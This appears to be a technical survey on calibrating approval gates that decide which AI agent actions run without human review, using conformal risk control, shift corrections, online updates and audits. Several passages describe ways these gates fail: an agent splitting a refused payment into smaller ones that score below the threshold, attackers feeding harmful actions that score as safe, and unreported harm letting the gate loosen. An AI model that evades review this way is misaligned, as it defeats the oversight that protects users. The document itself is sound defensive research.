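*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The user chooses a second number, δ, and the method keeps the true risk at or below α in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration draws. For each threshold, the deployer computes an upper confidence bound on the executed-harm rate, then raises the threshold only as far as the bound stays below α. Because harm can only rise with the threshold, the deployer can try many thresholds without correcting for multiple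 tests. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stricter assumption than exchangeability.

The choice of confidence bound matters greatly when harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed harm rate. With 999 actions and 95% confidence, it adds 3.9 percentage points, so it cannot support a risk budget below 3.9% even if none of the actions caused harm. The exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues say should always be used when the loss is 0 or 1, gives 0.30% in the same case.

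With the exact bound, a 1% budget at 95% confidence allows four harmful executions among the 999 instead of nine. Five are too many because an agent with a true harm rate of 1% would produce five or fewer about 6.7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The gate opened fully on this record under the average guarantee, but here it stays partly closed, with the threshold just below the highest-scoring of the five harmful actions. The extra reviews guard against an unlucky calibration set. They are unnecessary in this case because the true rate is 0.5%, but the deployer can't tell that from the record.

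### Why selective risk is harder to control

Bai and Jin define expected-value versions of both the executed-harm rate and selective risk. Write $\psi_j = 1$ if the gate runs new action $j$ without review and 0 if it escalates, and $L_j$ for the loss if the action runs. For a batch of $m$ new actions,

$$\text{marginal deployment risk} = \mathbb{E}[L_j\psi_j] \qquad\qquad \text{selective deployment risk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j\psi_j}{\max\left(1, \sum_{j=1}^{m}\psi_j\right)}\right]$$

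When every loss is 0 or 1, the marginal deployment risk is the expected executed-harm rate. The selective deployment risk approaches the selective risk as the batch grows. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal measure for a fixed total budget, because holding the marginal risk at $\alpha$ keeps the expected total loss over $m$ actions within $\alpha m$. They recommend the selective measure when only low-risk cases should run.

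Selective risk has a denominator that changes with the threshold and with chance. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) blames this random denominator for making selective risk "the harder object". Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows where the standard proof breaks. Keeping selective risk at or below α is the same as keeping the average of this loss at or below α:

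$$\ell_i(t) = h_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t] - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t] + \alpha$$

Every escalated action has a loss of α. Raising the threshold past a harmful action's score increases that action's loss from α to 1, while raising it past a safe action's score reduces the loss from α to 0. A stricter threshold can therefore have a higher average loss, so the step in the proof that compares the deployer's threshold with the observer's fails. The 2022 paper on conformal risk control gives a counterexample in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

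Other quantities a deployer might want to bound have the same defect. The combined loss from harm and reviews can fall or rise as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold means fewer reviews but more harm. Harm after review can also fall when the gate escalates fewer actions, if a heavy review load tires reviewers.

One general repair replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, so the loss never falls as the threshold loosens. This works well for losses that are already nearly monotone, but it is useless for selective risk. The strictest threshold escalates everything and gives every action a loss of α, so after the repair no action's loss is below α at any threshold. The extra 1 in the rule then pushes the total over the budget at every threshold, so the gate escalates everything.

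Angelopoulos instead measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one action is removed from the record. If it moves by at most $K$ places in the ranking of scores, the expected loss can exceed α by up to $2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]/(n+1)$. With 999 actions and a budget of 0.1%, each expected place of movement adds about 0.2 percentage points to this limit, twice the budget. $K$ tends to be small when the score ranks actions well, but the deployer has to estimate it by resampling the record. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proposes an explicit correction for finite samples that does not depend on the threshold's stability.

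Bai and Jin avoid the problem by deciding on a batch of $m$ actions together. They give each waiting action a number $E_j$, constructed from the calibration set so that $L_jE_j$ averages at most 1. A large $E_j$ is therefore evidence that the action is safe. Running every action with $E_j \ge 1/\alpha$ controls the marginal deployment risk. To control the selective risk, the gate runs the largest group of $k$ actions in which each has $E_j \ge m/(\alpha k)$, so the requirement loosens as more actions qualify. The method assumes only exchangeability. It suits a queue that someone processes overnight better than an agent that must wait for the gate's decision before each step.

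Selective risk can also be bounded with high probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, sort labelled cases by the model's confidence and run a binary search for the cut-off. At each step they apply the exact binomial bound to the accepted cases only, dividing δ by the number of steps to allow for the search. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong when it had to answer every time. Using about 5,000 labelled photographs and a δ of 0.1%, they guaranteed an error rate below 1% on the cases the network accepted. On separate test photographs, the network answered 78.6% of the time and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

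*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) runs a separate hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. The null hypothesis is that the risk at that threshold exceeds α, and the deployer may use any threshold where the test rejects it. Because each threshold has its own test, the method works even if risk does not rise or fall steadily with the threshold. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so the method needs a correction. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, but with 1,000 thresholds this more than triples the number of harm-free actions needed to certify one. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The deployer chooses an order in advance, usually from strict to lenient, tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure.

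With selective risk, the sequence of tests can't start at a very strict threshold, because few actions run there and the test has almost no data. Suppose the limit is 1% at 95% confidence. If 25 past actions would have run and none was harmful, the test still fails, because an agent with 1% risk would produce the same result 78% of the time. A sequence that starts there stops at once. It has to start at a threshold where at least 299 past actions would have run, and the deployer must choose that threshold without looking at the actions' outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted cases in their experiment, where the limit was a much looser 15%.

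*LEC* (2025) argues that high-probability bounds are often too conservative and instead bounds selective risk in expectation. This lets some more actions run without human approval, but it again exposes the deployer to the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

### Rare disasters

The true harm rate $b$ can be above zero even if none of $m$ executed actions caused harm. Such a record has probability $(1-b)^m$, so the largest $b$ that remains plausible at confidence $1-\delta$ solves $(1-b)^m = \delta$. Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial bound reduces to the same equation when there are no errors. For 95% confidence the solution is close to $3/m$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 labelled actions with no harm.

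| Highest acceptable harm rate | Fewest labelled actions, average guarantee | Fewest labelled actions, 95% confidence | Fewest labelled actions, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

All these figures assume no harmful executions, and either a threshold chosen in advance or a loss that rises with the threshold. A bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 actions with no harmful executions and about 47,000 with one. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search requires about 58,000 even with none, because it divides δ equally among its 16 steps.

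The agent also has to be considerably safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true rate of harm is exactly 1 in 10,000, it gets through 30,000 actions without harm only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, its true rate must be about 1 in 43,000.

Agents in the running example propose 30,000 actions in only three days, but labelling them all at a minute and $2 each takes 500 hours and costs $60,000. Labellers also miss some harmful actions. If they notice only three-quarters of them, finding no harmful actions among $m$ labelled ones supports a limit of about $4/m$ instead of $3/m$. A better risk score helps the gate find a large set of safe actions, but the deployer still needs just as many labels to show that the set is safe.

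### What an average leaves open

Even when a 0.1% limit on the overall executed-harm rate is correctly certified, one category of action can have a much higher rate. Suppose payments make up 1% of the running example's 10,000 daily actions, and all ten harmful actions that run without review are payments. The executed-harm rate is then 0.10% overall but 10% among payments. All ten could also affect a single customer. Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it averages over all cases and conditional if it holds for each kind of case. In the blood-pressure example, Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

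A conditional guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, if patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. The same reasoning applies to a gate. The record almost never contains the exact action now waiting, so it can't rule out that this action is certain to do harm. A gate that kept the executed-harm rate at 0.1% for each individual action could therefore run it at most one time in a thousand. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional average, which is the action's own probability of harm when outcomes are classed as either harmful or safe.

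Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, one that covers every group making up at least a given share of the population. A strict enough overall limit provides this. If the overall limit is 0.5%, no group with a tenth of the population can have a rate above 5%, even if it accounts for every failure. Their main theorem shows that, for prediction ranges, essentially no method does better. For a gate to hold the executed-harm rate to 0.1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of actions, this method needs an overall limit of 0.001%, which requires at least 99,999 labelled actions.

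Groups that the deployer defines in advance are easier to handle. A deployer can calibrate a separate threshold for each type of action, such as payments, emails or shell commands, using labelled examples of that type. With a 0.1% budget, each type needs at least 999 labelled examples, so twenty types need about 20,000 in total, and examples of rare types accumulate slowly. When a patient belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the widest margin among them. For a gate, this means applying the strictest threshold among the groups an action belongs to.

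The collection of groups cannot grow without limit. Barber and colleagues prove that, assuming only exchangeability, a guarantee for "actions similar to this one" that holds for every possible action and every degree of similarity is no easier than covering arbitrary groups once each action's description contains at least $2n+1$ numbers. For a record of $n = 999$ actions, that is 1,999 numbers. A deployer who wants such a guarantee needs shorter descriptions or a far longer record.

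The number of unreviewed harmful actions also varies from day to day. At a true executed-harm rate of exactly 0.1%, 10,000 proposed actions a day lead to ten on average, but about one day in twenty has 16 or more if harmful actions occur independently. The variation is larger if a single run can produce many of them. The error from an unlucky calibration set does not average out over time. In the example with 999 past actions, the 37% of gates that exceed the budget will keep exceeding it on average until someone recalibrates them.

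## Theory: what survives when conditions change

The bounds in the previous section hold only while new actions come from the same source as the recorded ones. Statisticians have developed corrections for several kinds of change, but each requires information that the original method did not need, such as how the mix of actions has changed or which unreviewed actions did harm.

### How agents break exchangeability

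New users and new tasks change the mix of actions. If an agent that mostly drafted emails starts running many shell commands, the record will have too few shell commands to represent current use. Statisticians call this covariate shift if each kind of action is still as dangerous as before. A new tool is worse because the record has none of its actions.

A new model version can change how often actions with a given score do harm. Suppose 0.1% of the old model's actions with a score of 0.3 did harm. The new model may make subtler mistakes that the scoring software misses, so that 1% of its actions with the same score do harm, and the old model's record would not show the increase.

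Steps within a run depend on one another. An agent that misreads a request at the start may take ten harmful steps, and those ten steps are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A deployer can treat whole runs, rather than single actions, as exchangeable and count a run as a loss if any harmful action in it goes unreviewed. But 1,000 actions in runs of 20 make only 50 runs, so the smallest budget the record can support is 1/51, or about 2% of runs. Replaying old runs is also unreliable, because if the gate had stopped the third step and a reviewer had refused it, the agent would have taken a different fourth step.

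The approval gate can change what the agent does. After a reviewer refuses a payment of $5,000, the agent may try ten payments of $500, each of which scores below the threshold. It can do this without intending to evade review, simply by looking for another way to finish the task. If developers then train the next version on finished tasks, they may make this behavior more common.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that the mix of actions stays the same. Suppose an attacker finds, by trial and error, a harmful action that scores as safe, and gets the agent to take it 100 times in a day. In the running example, unreviewed harmful actions rise from 10 to 110, and the executed-harm rate from 0.10% to 110/10,100, or 1.09%. This can happen even if the deployer calibrated perfectly, because the bound averages over the old mix of actions, in which this one was rare, and the attacker now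 chooses the mix.

### Reweighting the record

If only the mix has changed, the deployer can count the under-represented actions more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked this out for prediction ranges. Each recorded case gets a weight $w(X_i)$, which is how many times as common such cases are in current use as in the record. For a gate, the deployer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

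$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,L_i(t) + w(X_{n+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(X_{n+1})} \le \alpha$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The new action's own weight replaces the extra 1, so kinds of action that have become more common face a stricter test.

Suppose shell commands made up 10% of a record of 999 actions and now make up 40% of traffic. Each recorded shell command gets a weight of 4, and every other action gets 2/3. When a new shell command arrives, its weight adds 4/1,003, or 0.4%, to the left side. With a budget of 0.1%, no threshold can pass, so the gate escalates every shell command, which is 40% of traffic. The record would need about 4,000 actions before any shell command could run without review.

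Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They aimed for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time, and averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data. Without any shift, the ranges did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain wing sections and conditions, the figure fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios brought it back to 90.8%, but results varied more from one split to the next, because a few heavy cases carried most of the evidence. A common rule of thumb for this loss is the effective sample size:

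$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

In the shell-command example it is about 500, so the shift has cost the deployer half the record.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an exact condition for when reweighting works well. Normally the error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Reweighting keeps that rate if and only if the average squared weight is finite, no matter how large the largest weight is. In the example, the average squared weight is 2. If extreme weights are common enough to make this average infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. For instance, when the share of weights above $x$ falls off as $x^{-1.5}$, halving the error can take eight times as many cases.

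A deployer has to estimate the weights, but this requires no labels, only the action descriptions that the gate already logs. Errors in the weights are not always harmful. Pournaderi shows that fitting them partly on the calibration cases can make the result less variable than using the true ratios. But *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, warns that estimated ratios can weaken the guarantee.

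Reweighting can't help with a new tool, because there are no old cases to count more heavily. It also can't correct for a new model whose commands are more dangerous than they look, because the method assumes that only the mix of cases has changed.

### Bounds that loosen with the shift

A different approach accepts that old and new actions differ and adds a margin for the difference. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues let the deployer fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each recorded case in advance, typically lower for older cases. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the bound, the price is a weighted sum of distances. For a gate it reads

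$$\Pr(\text{next action is harmful and runs unreviewed}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $Z$ is the whole record followed by the new action, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new action and action $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under exchangeability, a swap does not change the distribution, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the old one.

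Suppose the latest 99 actions in the record come from the current model and the 900 before them come from its predecessor, with each old action at a distance of 1%. With equal weights, the lowest limit the record can support is 0.1% + 900 × 1%/1,000 = 1.0%. Dropping the old actions removes the distance term, but the remaining 99 can't support a limit below 1% either. At a distance of 0.1%, the old actions are worth keeping because they lower the limit to 0.19%. At 5%, the deployer should drop them because they raise it to 4.6%. In general, with $m$ actions from the current model, old actions lower the limit only if their distance is below $1/(m+1)$.

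The deployer doesn't know the distance. Estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point would take thousands of labelled actions from the new model, and the deployer could use those to calibrate on the new model alone. The formula is still useful for working out how large a shift a given budget allows. It also shows that anyone who reuses an old threshold is assuming the weighted sum is small.

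### Moving the threshold as harm appears

Online methods don't measure the shift at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen a model's prediction ranges after misses and narrow them after successes. Lekeufack and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions. A number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is, and after each action it changes by

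$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a step size. For a gate, let scores run from 0 to 1 and let the gate escalate every action with a score above $1 - \lambda$. The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and ran without review. The table follows 20 actions with $\alpha$ = 10% and $\eta$ = 0.2, so each harmful execution raises $\lambda$ by 0.18 and every other action lowers it by 0.02.

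| Action | λ before | What happens | Loss | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Runs, harmless | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | Runs, harmless | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | Runs, harmful | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.64 | Runs, harmful | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.82 | Gate escalates | 0 | 0.80 |
| 6–20 | 0.80, falling | No unreviewed harm | 0 each | 0.50 |

After 20 actions $\lambda$ is back where it started, and exactly 2 of the 20 did unreviewed harm, which is the 10% target. This is no coincidence. Adding up the updates over $T$ actions shows that the average loss equals $\alpha + (\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1)/(\eta T)$. Once $\lambda$ reaches a level $\lambda_{safe}$ at which the gate escalates everything, losses stop, so $\lambda$ can't climb more than one step beyond it. Therefore

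$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \le \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{safe} - \lambda_1 + \eta}{\eta T}$$

The argument uses no probability, so the bound holds for every possible sequence of actions, including one that an attacker chose.

But the bound only limits the average. In the table, the two harmful actions came one right after the other. With the running example's 10,000 actions a day and a budget of 0.1%, a week without harm lowers $\lambda$ enough to offset 70 harmful executions, and all 70 could happen in one afternoon without pushing the long-run average over the budget. A floor under $\lambda$ limits how many harmful executions a harm-free period can offset. It doesn't weaken the bound, because it can only make the gate stricter.

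The bound is also weak early on. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, the gate escalates everything when $\lambda$ is 1, and $\eta$ is 0.01, the extra term is 51/$T$. After the first day, the limit on the average is 0.61%, which is higher than the 0.5% the agent would produce with no gate. A step size of 1 reduces the extra term to 1.5/$T$, but then a single harmful execution makes the gate escalate everything for about the next 500 actions.

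Gibbs and Candès also bounded the error over shorter stretches. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that result relied on three unrealistic assumptions: the shift has a known size, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and the prediction model is never refitted. The later paper's method needs none of these assumptions and adapts when the size of the shift changes.

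Every version of the rule requires a setting strict enough to bring the loss under the target. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) states this condition formally. A gate meets it if the loss is unreviewed harm, because the gate can escalate everything. The condition can fail if the deployer counts harm after review. The weak reviewer's misses keep total harm above 0.43% at any threshold, so a target of 0.1% would make $\lambda$ rise forever while the harm continued.

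*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the update in Calibrated Collective Oversight, a system that chooses among an agent's candidate actions. Several weaker models score each candidate, and the system adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. It then subtracts $\lambda$ times that total from the candidate's value to the agent and picks the candidate with the highest result.

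The test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table gives results for one game, over ten playthroughs of 100 steps each.

| Policy | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
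| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The theorem's extra term is at least eight percentage points over 100 steps, and the rates came much closer to the targets than that. But the conditions were favourable, because a model judged every action for violations and so the update always had a loss to work with. Targets of 5% and more are far above what most deployers would accept for payments or deletions, and Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

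### Bounds that hold at every moment

Each time a deployer recalibrates on a growing record, bad luck can produce a threshold that exceeds the risk budget. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that corrections designed for a record of one fixed size will exceed the budget infinitely often if a deployer keeps applying them as the record grows. They propose a larger safety margin $\gamma_n$. The deployer chooses the highest threshold at which the observed harm rate is at most $\alpha - \gamma_n$, and with probability $1-\delta$ the true rate then stays within the budget at every record size. The margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$, and they prove that no margin that shrinks faster would work.

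For a budget of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula requires human approval for every action until about 7,200 actions have been recorded, compared with 2,995 for a bound that has to hold only once. With 100,000 recorded actions, the threshold may let through up to 62 harmful ones, while ordinary conformal risk control would allow 99. The method assumes independent draws from one distribution, and it extends to a shifted distribution only if the deployer knows the weights.

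*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) avoids assuming exchangeability by running a betting game for each candidate threshold, with a starting stake of 1. Whenever a threshold would have let an action through, the method multiplies that threshold's stake by $1 - b(h - \alpha)$, where $b$ is the size of the bet, $h$ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the harm limit. With a 5% limit and a bet of 0.5, a harmless action multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a harmful one by 0.525.

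If a threshold's selective risk is above the limit, its stake can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600. A stake that reaches 600 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe. With 15 thresholds and $\delta$ = 5%, a threshold passes when its stake reaches 600, and the gate uses the most lenient threshold that has passed. Reaching 600 takes about 260 actions in a row without harm at a 5% limit, and about 12,800 at a 0.1% limit.

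Khosravi and Huo tested the method on small specialist models that answer medical, legal, financial and scientific questions. A fixed program checked every answer. Over 480 streams of questions, the error rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. Adaptive conformal inference and four other online methods or heuristics exceeded the limit on about two-thirds of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit. Ordinary conformal risk control never exceeded it, but released no answers on 26 of the 48. In another 100 streams, the researchers kept training the models between rounds, and the new method stayed within the limit while releasing at least half of the answers.

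The paper also tests the method on 160 streams that put the questions in deliberately difficult orders. The method still stayed within its limit every time, but in 9 of the 16 test conditions it did so by releasing nothing. According to the abstract, however, the method keeps releasing answers in every condition. The reordered questions all came from the original test sets, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle inputs designed to fool the score.

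The proof also assumes that a threshold that is safe now will stay safe for the rest of a fixed period. In the basic version, a certificate never expires, so a threshold that passed before a model update stays in use after it. A second version resets all stakes at set times. In the paper's tests, re-certification after each reset took 100 to 400 rounds at limits of 5% and above. At a limit of 0.1%, each reset would close the gate for more than a day.

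### When the new model causes the shift

A developer who updates an agent can compute how probable any recorded action was under both the old and the new model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of these probabilities as the weight, which most people facing a shift have to estimate from samples.

They also use it to limit the new model. Write $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the old, trusted model takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi_t(a \mid x)$ for the new model's probability. The limited model follows

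$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

If the old model deletes a folder in 1% of similar situations and the new one in 10%, a cap of $\beta$ = 3 lowers the new model's rate to about 3%. The cap can range from very small, which reproduces the old model's behavior, to very large, which leaves the new model's behavior unchanged. The method starts with a small cap and raises it as long as the weighted estimate of harm, including a worst-case allowance for the next action, stays within the budget. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single recorded case.

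In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a protein-design problem, where many sequences are impossible to make. Without a cap on the share of impossible proposals, that share soon exceeded 80%. The cap held it near the chosen target, and targets above 60% produced slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on agents that use tools, where it would be harder to apply. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. A company that rents a model may not be able to see its probabilities. The ratios between the new and old models' probabilities also multiply over a run. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, the whole run gets a weight of about 117,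 and a few such runs would dominate the estimate. The guarantee also assumes that the situations stay the same while the model changes, but reading a refusal or an attacker's instructions puts an agent in a new situation.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study how well a system can predict when it may decline to answer. In their setting, an attacker can insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The system is penalized for each wrong answer and for each ordinary input it declines, but not for declining the attacker's inputs.

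Every algorithm faces a proven trade-off between wrong answers and needless refusals. For some simple problems, over $T$ inputs and for any $a$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either at least $T^a/32$ wrong answers or at least $T^{1-a}/2$ needless refusals, on average. With 10,000 inputs and $a$ = ½, that means about 3 errors or 50 needless refusals, which a deployer could tolerate. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm has a much weaker guarantee, under which errors and refusals can both grow as $T^{3/4}$, or 1,000 out of 10,000 ignoring constant factors. Even this guarantee assumes that a fixed rule of limited complexity separates right from wrong answers, and that the attacker can't falsify the labels.

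The bound from the online update is the most relevant of these results for agents because it already covers attackers. But the update limits an attack only by reacting to observed harm, so the attacker succeeds a number of times first, and unnoticed harm causes no reaction. A fixed rule that blocks a dangerous type of action works no matter how often anyone attempts it, which is another reason to keep such rules alongside a threshold.

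### Harm that surfaces late or never

Online updates require the loss from every action the gate lets through, but nobody reviewed those actions. The deployer may not discover a wrong payment until the end of the month, and may never discover a leaked file. The loss is also unknown for escalated actions that the reviewer refuses, because those actions never run. The deployer could use the reviewer's verdicts as labels, but the weak reviewer approves most of the harmful actions that the gate escalates. Those approvals would make correct escalations look like false alarms, giving the deployer a reason to loosen the gate.

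Delay alone doesn't stop the average from converging. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss arrives within $D$ actions, the extra term in the bound grows by about $D/T$. In the running example, a one-week delay is 70,000 actions, so this increase would take 70 million actions, or 19 years, to fall to 0.1%. That is the worst case, in which nearly everything goes wrong during the delay. In a milder case, a fault that lets through all of the agent's usual harm would cause 350 harmful executions before the first report arrived.

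Unreported harm is a more serious problem because missing reports, unlike random errors in the reported losses, don't average out over time. Suppose only one in five harmful executions is ever reported. An agent with no approval gate and a true harm rate of 0.5% would then have a reported rate of 0.1%. With a budget of 0.1%, the update would gradually stop escalating anything, and the deployer's dashboard would still show harm within budget.

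Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a system that gets a thumbs up or down only on the answers it gives. When an answer is wrong, every more lenient threshold would have made the same mistake, so the system learns about those thresholds too. Using this, their method learns as fast, up to constants, as a system that sees the correct answer every time. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a standard method's error bound would be about 30 times larger. Their method controlled selective risk in question-answering tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1, including tests with shifting and adversarial questions.

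Their bound on the number of errors above the target grows as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of actions. The running example reaches one million actions after 100 days. A 0.1% limit then allows 1,000 harmful executions, and the bound, ignoring constants, allows another 1,000, so the total could be twice the limit. The guarantee also assumes that someone rates every answer immediately, which is plausible for a chat but not for a background agent.

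Random audits would supply the missing labels. The deployer picks a fixed share of unreviewed actions at random, and someone investigates each one thoroughly. Random selection makes the results representative of all unreviewed actions, including those whose harm would never have surfaced. Khosravi and Huo show that their certificates remain valid if the checker looks at only a random fraction of cases, although certification can take proportionally longer. If 10% of unreviewed actions are audited, certifying a harm limit of 0.1% could take about 128,000 harm-free actions instead of 12,800.

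In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) build a response system on such audits. It labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. The system makes only minor adjustments while the bound is below a limit, but once the bound exceeds it, the system hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. They tested it on image classifiers with a 20% error limit and labels that arrived 50 steps late. On tissue images from a changing series of hospitals, a system that only raised alarms had 46 safety violations, the same controller without the audit-based bound had 7, and the full system had none. The full system also recovered in 62 steps, compared with 98 without the bound, but its operating cost was about a third higher.

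Verifying an agent's limit takes many more labels than verifying a 20% limit, because the agent's limit is much lower. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10 of a day's 9,600 unreviewed actions were harmful, the deployer would have to audit about 2,300 of them and find no harm. At $2 each, these audits would cost $4,600 a day, nearly six times as much as the gate's 400 reviews.

Smaller audits can still reveal a large change, but slowly. If the deployer audits 5% of unreviewed actions, or 480 a day, it finds one of the ten daily harmful actions about every two days. Suppose a new model version doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the deployer would need nearly three weeks of audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then, the new version would have taken about 180 more harmful actions than the old one would have.

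## Experiments: whether models know when to ask

A conformal bound still holds when the risk score is poor, but the gate has to escalate far more actions. In the running example, the gate escalates 400 of the 10,000 daily actions, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. The table shows how many actions it would have to escalate to catch 40 harmful ones at different values of the AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks harmful actions above safe ones. The counts hold if the scores of safe and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

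| AUROC of the risk score | Actions escalated to include 40 of the 50 harmful ones |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 8,000 |
| 0.58 | about 7,100 |
| 0.64 | about 6,300 |
| 0.85 | about 2,700 |
| 0.97 | about 400 |

A gate with only 400 escalations therefore needs an AUROC of about 0.97. Researchers who measured models' confidence during agent runs mostly found AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.85, and those were for predicting whether a task would fail, not whether an action would do harm.

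### Act or Escalate?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight language models escalate at the right time, using decisions that people had already made. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas, and the results below exclude this dataset.

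In the first turn of each test, the model predicted the human decision. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most cases came with a hint about how predictable they were, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They called the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time its implicit threshold.

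The implicit thresholds were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B they were above 100%, meaning the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds was wrong, because the prompts did not mention costs. But a deployer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, from the same developer, would get a much less cautious agent without changing any instructions.

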